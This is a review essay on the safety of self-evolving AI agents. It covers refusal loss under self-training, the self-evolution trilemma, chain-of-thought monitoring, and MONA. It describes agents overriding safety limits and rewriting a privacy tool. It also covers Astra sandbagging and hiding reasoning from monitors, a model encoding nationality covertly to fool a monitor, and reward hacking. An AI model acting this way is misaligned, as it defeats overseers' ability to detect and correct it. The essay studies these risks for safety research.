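The figures for all the versions tried are more informative. The self-updating agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanging ones failed in 833 of the same number (24%). Both agents failed in 591 cases, so more than half of the self-updating agents' failures might well have happened without any updates. The self-updating agent alone failed in 514 cases and the unchanging one alone in 242, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even the 8-point gap probably exaggerates what would happen in normal use, since the search was designed to find this kind of failure.

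The comparison still gives good evidence that self-updates can cause harm. The updates also made the agents more useful, raising the share of the final tests they completed from 36% to 47%. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One agent rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request.

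Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can blame the updating process as a whole but not a particular update. To blame a particular update, they would need to compare two agents that differ only in that update. Another weakness is that Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own, and no person did so at that scale.

### Forgetting, or a reward for saying yes?

When the weights change, the loss of refusals has two obvious explanations. The model may forget how to refuse, because coding practice never exercises that ability and the updates alter the weights behind it. Or it may learn to comply, because in every practice task only an attempt can earn a reward.

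Shao and colleagues looked for what had made Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coding model less safe. They checked the tasks and solutions it had produced and found only ordinary programming, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without any RL. The original model's share of safe responses on HarmBench was 70.5%. RL had lowered it to 63.5%, but imitation lowered it to 52.3%, more than twice as large a fall.

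RL therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect "optimisation pressure", meaning that training for one ability overrides others. This explanation fits, but it would apply to almost any further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning weakens the refusals of safety-trained chatbots, even when people choose only harmless examples. Self-training seems to have the same problem, but it may go on for much longer, and nobody selects the data.

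Later work by Qi and colleagues suggests that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't help with that" and giving the harmful answer after "Sure, here is". Further training can therefore undo much of the safety training by making the second opening only a little more likely. Thousands of coding tasks in which every good reply starts on the problem straight away could easily do that.

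In this account, forgetting and learning to comply are hard to tell apart. Training the same model on plain text that contains no requests could help separate them. If it still refused less often afterwards, forgetting alone would be enough to explain the loss. Neither explanation applies to SE-Agent or the AFlow workflow, since their weights never changed. The model could still refuse as well as before, but its notes or the selection step made a refusal less likely to reach the user.

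### Anchoring the features behind refusals

If the loss is a side effect of training, developers might prevent it by protecting the parts of the network that produce refusals. Liu and colleagues tried to do this. They used transcoders, small networks that translate the activity inside a language model into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to a refusal:

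contribution = activity of the feature × change in log-probability of refusing per unit of activity.

If a feature has an activity of 2 and each unit of activity adds 0.3 to the log-probability of refusing, the feature contributes 0.6. The researchers calculated each feature's contribution for 1,429 prompts from three collections and kept the features that contributed strongly in all three. They call these features, which made up 1.2 to 1.8% of the total, the safety circuit.

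The researchers checked that they had found the right features by switching them off. The Llama model's refusal rate on new requests fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features moved the rate by no more than about 8 percentage points in either direction.

They then added a penalty to self-training:

training objective = task performance − *λ* × *D*.

*D* measures how far the activity of the safety features has moved from its original level on a sample of prompts, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise that change. An update that improves the model's maths is penalised only if it disturbs these features, in which case the improvement has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

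With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95%. The Gemma model with 9 billion parameters refused 98.5% of harmful requests after 500 steps, compared with 69.9% without the penalty, and its average task score was almost the same, at 64.6 and 64.7. After 5,000 steps, the smaller Gemma model refused 95.8%, compared with 61.2% without the penalty, and scored half a point lower on the tasks. The researchers also tried adding a separate reward model that penalised unsafe answers, but it preserved refusals less well and slowed learning more.

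These results suggest that the models could get better at maths and code without giving up refusals. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that a model must lose its alignment in a closed loop, with no new information from people.

But the protection may make the model less useful than the task scores suggest. Liu and colleagues give *λ* as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When they varied it for the Llama model, the model refused only about 90% of harmful requests at 0.5. At 0.8 it refused more than 95%, but it also refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

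Liu and colleagues also prove that if *D* stays below a small value *ε*, the average refusal rate changes by at most a constant times √*ε*. The proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the protected features. But the Llama model still refused almost half of harmful requests with those features switched off, so refusals must also depend on other parts of the network, which the penalty doesn't constrain.

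Anchoring needs no new human labels, but it only preserves what the model learned from earlier labels. It can't correct a mistake in the original safety training or teach the model to be careful with abilities it gains later. For example, a model that learned to run a laboratory would need judgement the original model never had about dangerous experiments.

### Cheaper repairs

Shao and colleagues tested simpler remedies. After self-training, they trained one model on 1,000 examples of safe answers. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. They also added a sentence to the workflow's selection step telling it to avoid harmful solutions. The table compares these remedies with anchoring. All figures are percentages, and higher is safer.

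| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7B Qwen model) | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8, with safe examples |
| Weights (2B Gemma model, 5,000 steps) | Refusals of harmful requests | 98.7 | 61.2 | 95.8, with anchoring |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9, with the instruction |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1, with the added sentence |

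The instruction about memories seems worth adding because it didn't reduce the number of software problems SE-Agent solved, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. In the refund and medical cases, the same approach lowered the rate of bad decisions from 72% to 51%. Extra safety training recovered more of what the model it was tested on had lost, but it requires outside data and human supervision, which makes the system less independent. If the model keeps training itself afterwards, it will presumably need the safety training again.

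A warning worked much better for tools from the internet. When the researchers told the models to assess each project and refuse any that seemed unsafe, the best model's refusal rate rose from 7% to 69%. Models that were weaker at coding improved less, probably because they couldn't recognise malicious code even when they looked for it.

Das and colleagues found that after Kimi K2.5 updated itself, its reasoning kept unsupported claims in 70% of cases, up from 43%, and overrode a safety limit in 39%, up from 21%. They built a monitor to try to catch harmful actions by reading the agent's reasoning before it acted. Statistical classifiers flagged suspicious reasoning, and another language model then checked it. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

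Monitoring an agent's reasoning only works if the developer can read it, and Grok's was encrypted. The monitor stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool before the agent saves it and checking it again whenever the agent uses it for something new, but they haven't tested how well this works.

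## Is loss of alignment inevitable in a closed loop?

Self-training weakened refusals in multiple experiments, but anchoring kept refusal rates above 95%, which suggests that the loss is avoidable. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), however, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable in a sealed system. They say a society of AI agents can do at most two of three things: keep improving itself, stay completely isolated, and remain as safe as it began. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

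### Safety as a distance

To prove anything about safety, Wang and colleagues had to quantify it. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over everything it might write, and measure it against an ideal distribution, π\*, which gives each text the probability it ought to have by human standards of safety. Nearly all of π\*'s probability is on a set of safe outputs. Nobody can write π\* down or sample from it, so it serves only as a fixed reference for measurement.

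The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π\* and the system's actual distribution at round *t*, *P*ₜ:

*D*(π\* ‖ *P*ₜ) = sum over all outputs *z* of π\*(*z*) · log [π\*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)].

The divergence is zero when the system's output distribution matches π\* and grows as the system less often produces outputs that are common under π\*. Suppose we only distinguish safe outputs from unsafe ones, and π\* gives safe outputs a probability of 99%. A system that is safe 90% of the time then has a divergence of about 0.07, and one that is safe half the time has a divergence of about 0.64.

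An agent that answered every message with the same polite refusal would hurt nobody, but its divergence by this measure would be infinite, because it would never give the other answers that π\* allows. A growing divergence can therefore mean that a system is becoming dangerous or just repetitive, and Wang and colleagues count both as a loss of safety.

Isolation means that nothing outside the system brings in information about π\*. If Θₜ stands for the weights of all the agents at round *t*, then

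P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π\*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

This isolation is much stricter than training without human labels. A developer who never labelled an answer, but who read some of the output and undid a bad update, would break it. Absolute Zero is isolated in this sense while it trains, even though a Python interpreter checks every answer, because the interpreter supplies facts about code and none about human values.

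### Why a sealed system learns nothing new about people

Under isolation, human values can affect the system only through its starting weights:

π\* → Θ₀ → data₁ → Θ₁ → data₂ → Θ₂ → …

Each item in the chain depends only on the one before it, plus chance. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that no step in such a chain can add information about the first item:

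*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The same rule applies to a photocopy of a photocopy. It may be as sharp as the page it was made from, but it can't restore a word missing from that page.

The rest of the argument explains how behaviours get lost. In each round the agents produce *N* outputs, may discard some by their own criteria, and train to imitate those they keep. If a behaviour has probability *q*, the chance that it appears in none of the *N* outputs is (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

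Suppose an assistant asks permission before deleting a file in 1% of its outputs, and the system draws 200 samples. On average, two samples will include this behaviour, but the chance that none will is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model that copies the frequencies in its samples will then assign the behaviour zero probability, so it can never appear in later samples. Getting exactly one example, which happens 27% of the time, cuts the probability to 0.5% and raises the chance of losing the behaviour in the next round to 37%. With 2,000 samples, the chance of losing it in the first round is only about two in a billion.

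Real networks don't copy exactly, and can produce outputs missing from the last batch. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that if neither a behaviour nor anything close to it appears in the samples, its probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. They conclude that rare safe behaviours decay and the divergence grows, either because unsafe outputs replace them or because the remaining safe outputs become less varied.

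### Copies of copies

This is close to model collapse, which researchers had studied earlier as a threat to the quality of language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with errors it would never have made. For example, when given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the fifth generation continued it with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

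Shumailov and colleagues also showed that exact copying always ends with the system settling on a single output. The chance of settling on any given output equals that output's original probability, so the habit of asking permission, which starts at 1%, has a 1% chance of taking over completely and a 99% chance of vanishing.

But the same result also counts against the trilemma, because copying destroys variety without favouring unsafe answers over safe ones. If a model responds safely to a dangerous request 95% of the time, endless copying has a 95% chance of making it always safe and a 5% chance of making it always unsafe, so the average rate of safe responses stays at 95%. A 5% chance of a model that always complies with the request would still be a serious risk, and good behaviours that start out rare will usually disappear.

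The theorem covers only the rounds in which a behaviour goes missing and leaves out the rest. In the file example, the probability drops to zero 13% of the time and averages 1.15% the other 87%, so the overall average is still exactly 1%. The divergence grows on average because losses of probability affect it more than gains do. The theorem may therefore be right about the divergence without showing that a typical system becomes more dangerous.

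Collapse also turned out to be avoidable. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training, the model got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that small language models trained on children's stories deteriorated when newly generated text replaced the old data each round, but not when it was added to the original stories and earlier generated text.

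A simple mathematical model shows why. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add ten units. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds 1/*i*² units, and the total never exceeds about 1.64. Accumulating data didn't fully protect every kind of model, since the error of one that generated faces still rose slowly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a large accumulation of synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone, and that keeping the synthetic share small avoids collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regularly adding new real data as another remedy.

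Only the last of these remedies needs anything new from people. A system could keep its original safety examples, or a frozen copy of its original weights, and train against them indefinitely without further human input. If we count the stored material as part of the system's state, the system is isolated and its information about π\* never falls. Anchoring works much like this, with little loss of performance. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and rolling them back if they have drifted too far. They present this as a way to ease the trilemma, but it looks more like a counterexample, because it requires no new information about human values.

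### "Cannot increase" is not "must decrease"

The data processing inequality has a "less than or equal to" sign, so a system that forgets nothing satisfies it. Wang and colleagues write in their conclusion that information about safety "inevitably decays", but that doesn't follow from the inequality. Their formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade once some safe behaviours have become very rare. In a September follow-up, *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that a closed loop can only "preserve or reduce" its information, and that this doesn't determine when the information will run out.

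Information about people's wishes also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent that always did the opposite of what people wanted would carry as much of it as one that always obeyed.

The argument also has a technical gap. Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, so it can be above zero only if π\* is uncertain. For example, if human values could be any of four equally likely sets, weights that revealed the true one would carry two bits of information. But Wang and colleagues define π\* as one fixed distribution. Strictly, the information is then zero at the start, and the inequality shows only that it stays zero. They could repair this by assigning probabilities to many possible versions of π\*, but the result would then describe an average over those versions and might not hold for the actual one.

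Their model also allows the system to filter its own outputs, which can make it safer. Suppose 90% of its outputs are safe and it uses what it learned before isolation to discard half of the unsafe ones. Training on the rest raises the safe share to 94.7%, and another round raises it to 97.3%. This would stop working if the system's judgement got worse as its weights changed, but isolation alone doesn't cause that.

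A filter can just as easily remove safe behaviour. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested agents whose instructions included several safety rules, such as asking the owner before deleting data. The researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time, and the system accepted a deletion only if it significantly raised success on a batch of tasks. When asking the owner lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six runs with batches of 20 tasks kept their protection, and all six with batches of 40 lost it. The larger batch made it easier to detect that the agent did better without the rule. In the copying example, by contrast, a larger sample makes a rare safe behaviour more likely to survive, so an engineer who enlarged the batch for that reason could make this problem worse.

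The agents in the proof imitate their own output, but most of the self-training systems in the earlier experiments use RL. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if some signal of success guides its changes, which rules out plain copying. The information inequality still applies to RL against a Python interpreter, because the interpreter's feedback contains no information about human values. The sampling argument applies less directly, because RL changes a behaviour's probability based on the reward it earns as well as whether it appears in the sample.

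The inequality also limits what an agent can learn by thinking less than it seems to. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that by the usual definitions of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because its skill followed from the rules of the game and a short algorithm. Those definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. An isolated agent might similarly work out consequences of values it already has, such as that a rule against deceiving users also covers misleading charts, but it couldn't work out a preference that nothing in its training had revealed.

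None of this makes closed loops safe. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) observes that most mathematical guarantees for learning systems assume that the tasks and the evaluator don't depend on the learner. In a closed loop both do, so a guarantee may hold, weaken or fail, depending on the problem. Some loops stabilize if each update changes the data only slightly.

### Did the experiments test the theorem?

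Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on Moltbook, which they treat as a closed system. They describe agents that joined an invented religion, Crustafarianism, and wrote doctrines for it. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, later agents added details to the plan. One bot repeatedly answered a call to overthrow humanity with the same bland compliment about software architecture. Wang and colleagues explain this behaviour by analogy with thermodynamics. They argue that contradicting another agent takes effort, so agents drift towards agreement without people to correct them. They didn't measure this effort, and a few striking threads can't show that the agents became less safe after joining.

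Moltbook wasn't closed either. Without human prompting, an agent there wakes on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used this clue to classify the 9,838 agents with enough posts, and found that 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect clue, because an agent may post irregularly for other reasons, but a security flaw had also let people post directly as any agent.

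*Form Without Function* (2026) attributes most behaviour on the site to the agents' instructions and underlying models, and finds little sign of real social influence. When the platform's hard rules changed, behaviour changed overnight. Wang and colleagues give no evidence that the agents trained on one another's posts, the process their theorem describes.

They also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for 20 rounds. One system trained by RL, following the design of *Dr. Zero*. In the other, agents talked to one another and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to defeat refusals. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), the RL system's average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The success rate of attacks on the memory system also rose, but more slowly. Both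 systems got worse at picking true answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the memory system declined faster.

These results fit the other measurements of safety drift, but they don't test the theorem. The theorem is about imitation, and the RL system learned from rewards. The system also may not have been isolated, because *Dr. Zero* as published searches English Wikipedia, which contains a lot of information about what people value, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the search engine. They had no comparison group that received human correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. It also may not have met the trilemma's first condition, continued improvement, because the gains in the original *Dr. Zero* experiments had largely stopped after two or three rounds.

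Twenty rounds are too few to show what happens in the long run. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps, found that even harmless experience made them less safe, and left longer periods as an open question. Jiang (2026) reviews the published evidence in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* and concludes that it "remains open" whether a loop without any human input can preserve a safety property. The proof also seems to me to leave this open, since it gives only a reason to expect trouble.

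### Does contact with the world help?

Silver and Sutton also warn in their essay that an agent without grounding in the real world will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge. Their warning concerns facts rather than values, which are the subject of the trilemma. Grounded rewards can correct an agent's false belief about exercise without giving it any information about what people want.

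A health assistant might serve two towns where people's bodies respond to exercise in the same way. People in one town are happy for it to share their records with employers, but people in the other would be horrified. If the assistant sees only heart rates and hours of sleep, its data from the two towns will look the same (unless the worry keeps people awake), so it can't learn to treat them differently. A signal adds information about people's values only if it would have been different had their values been different, which is true of a complaint but mostly not of a resting heart rate.

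Silver and Sutton include people's reactions among their signals, such as a user's reported satisfaction, so their agents wouldn't be isolated in the trilemma's sense. But the reactions still have to come from everyone whose interests matter, and the customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds received them from only some of those people.

Ineffable's planned superlearner is a more extreme case. A language model enters a closed loop with a great deal of information about human values, some of which it may lose, whereas an agent that begins with random weights and learns in a simulated world starts with none. By the data processing inequality, the agent can learn no more there about what people value than its designers put into the simulation and the reward.

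## Can people still understand, test and correct a system that keeps learning?

If an agent knows little about what people value, or gradually loses what it knew, people have to notice and correct it. Silver and Sutton concede that this would be harder with their agents, which would act alone for long periods and might reason in ways people can't follow. Developers can currently read much of a language model's reasoning, test the model before release, and stop or retrain it if it misbehaves.

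### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A chain-of-thought monitor is another program, usually a second language model, that reads this text and flags anything suspicious. The operator can then block the action or ask a person to review it. Monitoring works fairly often because models tend to write their plans openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved.

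Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why language models reason in text. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text, much as a person multiplying two large numbers needs paper. The second is that a model may write out its steps even when it could solve the problem without them, because it learned to use language from people.

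A model's written reasoning may not reveal a harmful act. If the act takes little thought, it may leave no trace in the text. Even when the act is difficult, the model may make the text look innocent by leaving out the incriminating part or giving ordinary words a private meaning.

More RL could also make a model's written reasoning harder to read. In RLHF, nearly all the training pressure came from data that people had written or rated. A reward for the right final answer doesn't train the model to make the steps before it readable, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero already mixed two languages in one line of reasoning. Developers could reward reasoning that looks clear and harmless, but a model may then learn to hide its real reasons. If agents found the non-verbal ways of thinking that Silver and Sutton hope for, there would be no written reasoning to monitor.

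RL doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning can become easier to monitor early in training with verifiable rewards, but only with suitable training data. Varied data and instruction-following examples helped. Better reasoning scores did not by themselves make reasoning more transparent, so developers can't assume that a model will become easier to monitor as its reasoning improves.

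### Astra's quieter reasoning

The problem became real in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An earlier OpenAI study had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the score for such control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

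When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage as well. Just telling it about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the habit of thinking aloud has weakened, but the need to do so for harder tasks has so far remained. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions.

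Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the design of its network. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, which OpenAI used in part of Astra. Such a network sends information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can do more steps without putting them into words. The technique saves computing power, which gives every company a reason to adopt it. But Astra also differs from Sol in its abilities and training, so we can't tell from comparing the two models how much of the change came from recurrent depth.

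*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its current job, and finds no promising replacement at OpenAI. The prediction is based on one model's results. OpenAI draws a similar but milder conclusion, that it needs ways to check a model's alignment without relying on the model's reasoning.

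Developers can also damage the reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during RL, but after investigating, it judged that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had caused. A company that trains a model once can investigate such a mistake after training ends, but if an agent never stops training, the mistake could keep shaping it during the investigation.

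### Can training make reasoning more informative?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat readable reasoning as something to train for. They reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. For one prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for pair *i* is

*r*ᵢ = [log π(*o*ᵢ | prompt, *z*ᵢ) − log (average of π(*o*ᵢ | prompt, *z*ₖ) over all the *z*ₖ)] / length of *o*ᵢ.

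Suppose a health assistant makes two attempts, and the first gives the one-token answer "gym". If the model assigns "gym" a probability of 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the second's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the reasoning is so vague that "gym" is equally likely after either attempt's, the reward is zero. The model could cheat by inventing a code in which, say, "the weather is nice" means "gym". To discourage this, the method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

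The researchers tested the method on a model they had trained to cheat on coding tasks while hiding the cheating from a monitor. At first, the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the model's extra training, it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the catch rate to only 3.9%, so most of the gain didn't come from length.

In another experiment, the researchers used their method to repair reasoning that had become less clear because of training to keep it short. On a set of hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost clarity and kept 80% of the savings in length.

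This is a real improvement, and it needed no labels for bad behaviour. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheats. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains survive further training, which is the main question for an agent that trains every day. They cite research in which models learned to conceal their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. An agent that keeps reading and learning could come across such documents by itself.

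### Testing a version that no longer exists

Safety tests done before release go out of date if an agent keeps learning. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that even an agent with good intentions at one moment becomes a different agent as it runs, because it thinks of new options and sees its surroundings differently. The small-scale experiments on safety drift give this some support.

Developers can keep testing a system as it learns, but the number of tests needed grows quickly. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that an assistant does something harmful in fewer than one case in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 tests without a single failure, because an assistant that fails once in 1,000 cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. If a million people each have an assistant that learns from them, running those 3,000 tests on every assistant each week would take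 three billion tests a week. The developer could test a sample of the assistants instead, but might then miss a few that had learned something dangerous from unusual users.

An agent that learns from all its experience can also learn from tests. If developers reward it for passing them, it may get better at recognising tests and behave well only during them. Developers could prevent this by running each test on a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy, but that would not help if the agent had already learned to spot artificial situations, as Astra often can.

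Monitoring after release suits a changing system better because it follows the version people are using. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. Such monitoring catches harm as it begins rather than before release, and it partly depends on the model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

### When the evidence comes late

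People can correct a chatbot's bad answer as soon as they read it. It can be harder to tell when an agent with a goal months away needs correcting, because it may have good reasons for steps that look bad. For example, an exercise plan might leave the user tired for two weeks, and the user might make the same complaint whether the plan was sound or harmful.

Suppose the health assistant starts recommending a new plan whose effects become clear after 13 weeks, and 1,000 people start it each week. By the time the first results arrive, 13,000 people are following it. A cautious developer would limit the plan to 200 people until the results came in. But somebody has to recognise the plan as new to apply that limit, and an agent that adjusts its advice slightly every day may never make a change that looks big enough to review.

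Stopping an agent is easier than repairing it, as long as the agent doesn't resist. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model's reasoning becomes less readable during training, developers might go back to an earlier version. For an agent that has learned from its user for a year, this could discard months of useful knowledge along with the fault. Developers would also need to know when the fault began, and in the SEABENCH experiments, researchers could attribute faults to an agent's self-updates in general but not to any particular one.

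Developers could reduce the loss by saving copies of the agent often and recording the purpose of each update. They could also make the agent learn in stages and test it between them. Pausing for tests gives up some of the continual learning that Silver and Sutton want, though a weekly pause would probably make very little difference to a health assistant.

### How strong is the physical brake?

The slow pace of physical experiments, which Silver and Sutton count as a safety benefit, would limit some kinds of progress much more than others. Suppose a drug takes four years of research and analysis and six years of trials. If AI does the research and analysis 100 times faster, developing the drug still takes just over six years instead of ten.

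Software has much less of this delay. Suppose a ten-week project to improve a training method consists of nine weeks of thinking and programming and one week of waiting for computers. The same speed-up would cut the total to about 1.1 weeks. Mathematics needs no physical experiments either, since a program can check the proofs.

Slow experiments limit an agent's progress most in medicine, materials and robotics, and least in AI research itself, where self-improvement would happen. Computing power still limits AI research, since large training runs take time and new chips need factories. Slow experiments also delay the people overseeing the agent. If a treatment has a side effect that appears after five years, they must wait five years for the evidence, just as the agent must.

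### Would kindness in a simulation carry over?

Silver has suggested that the simulated worlds in which Ineffable's agents learn could also reveal how they treat weaker agents. Simulation has clear advantages over real-world testing because researchers can repeat a situation thousands of times, change one detail, and observe an agent's worst behavior without endangering people.

However, a strong agent may be kind to a weak one for several reasons, and its behaviour can look the same whichever reason it has. Suppose the weaker agents in a simulated village grow food and trade it. A stronger agent that protects them eats better, so RL teaches it to protect them. If it later meets people who have nothing to trade, its past behaviour is little help in predicting how it will treat them. If it didn't protect them, that would be goal misgeneralisation, as in the CoinRun experiment.

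Byrnes rejects the idea that an agent with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. He thinks people find this idea natural because most of them have innate social drives. Training might turn self-interested cooperation into a general habit, but nobody can assume that it will.

A good test would therefore include weak agents that can never repay a favour or take revenge, and chances to exploit them unobserved. If the stronger agent still treated them well in many kinds of world, that would be much better evidence, but only about how it treats simulated creatures. It might treat people differently because they are more useful, more threatening or simply unfamiliar. It might also behave differently if it could tell a simulation from reality. AIs can badly misjudge which one they are in, as the Claude models that attacked real companies did.

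### MONA and approval of single steps

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to remove the reason for long deceptive plans instead of detecting them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind. An ordinary RL agent chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected reward from all later steps.

A MONA agent maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

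The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent's own later rewards don't count, so it can learn to do things that help in the future only if the overseer can see why they would.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the overseer checks only that the tests are correct, easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point at the first step. The program then earns another point if the tests are easy, but only 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary RL trains the model on the total, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so it gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

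Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Models trained with ordinary RL scored higher on tests they had written themselves but lower on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA showed the opposite pattern, although both methods used the same rewards.

In their second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

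The model trained with ordinary RL learned to convey applicants' nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when she was English. The monitor didn't detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, which showed that it had been using them. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change.

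The monitor may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before RL began.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. Ordinary RL learned to do this, while MONA didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the published results of a neural-network version, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

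That agent had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with a learned one, trained to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. With the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. An agent this weak also has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer works until somebody runs the longer test.

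### What MONA gives up

MONA can't stop a trick that fits into one step. In the coding experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. The agent also has an incentive to make its next step look better to the overseer than it is. Developers would have to make the steps small enough to judge, but a very capable agent might still do a lot of damage in one.

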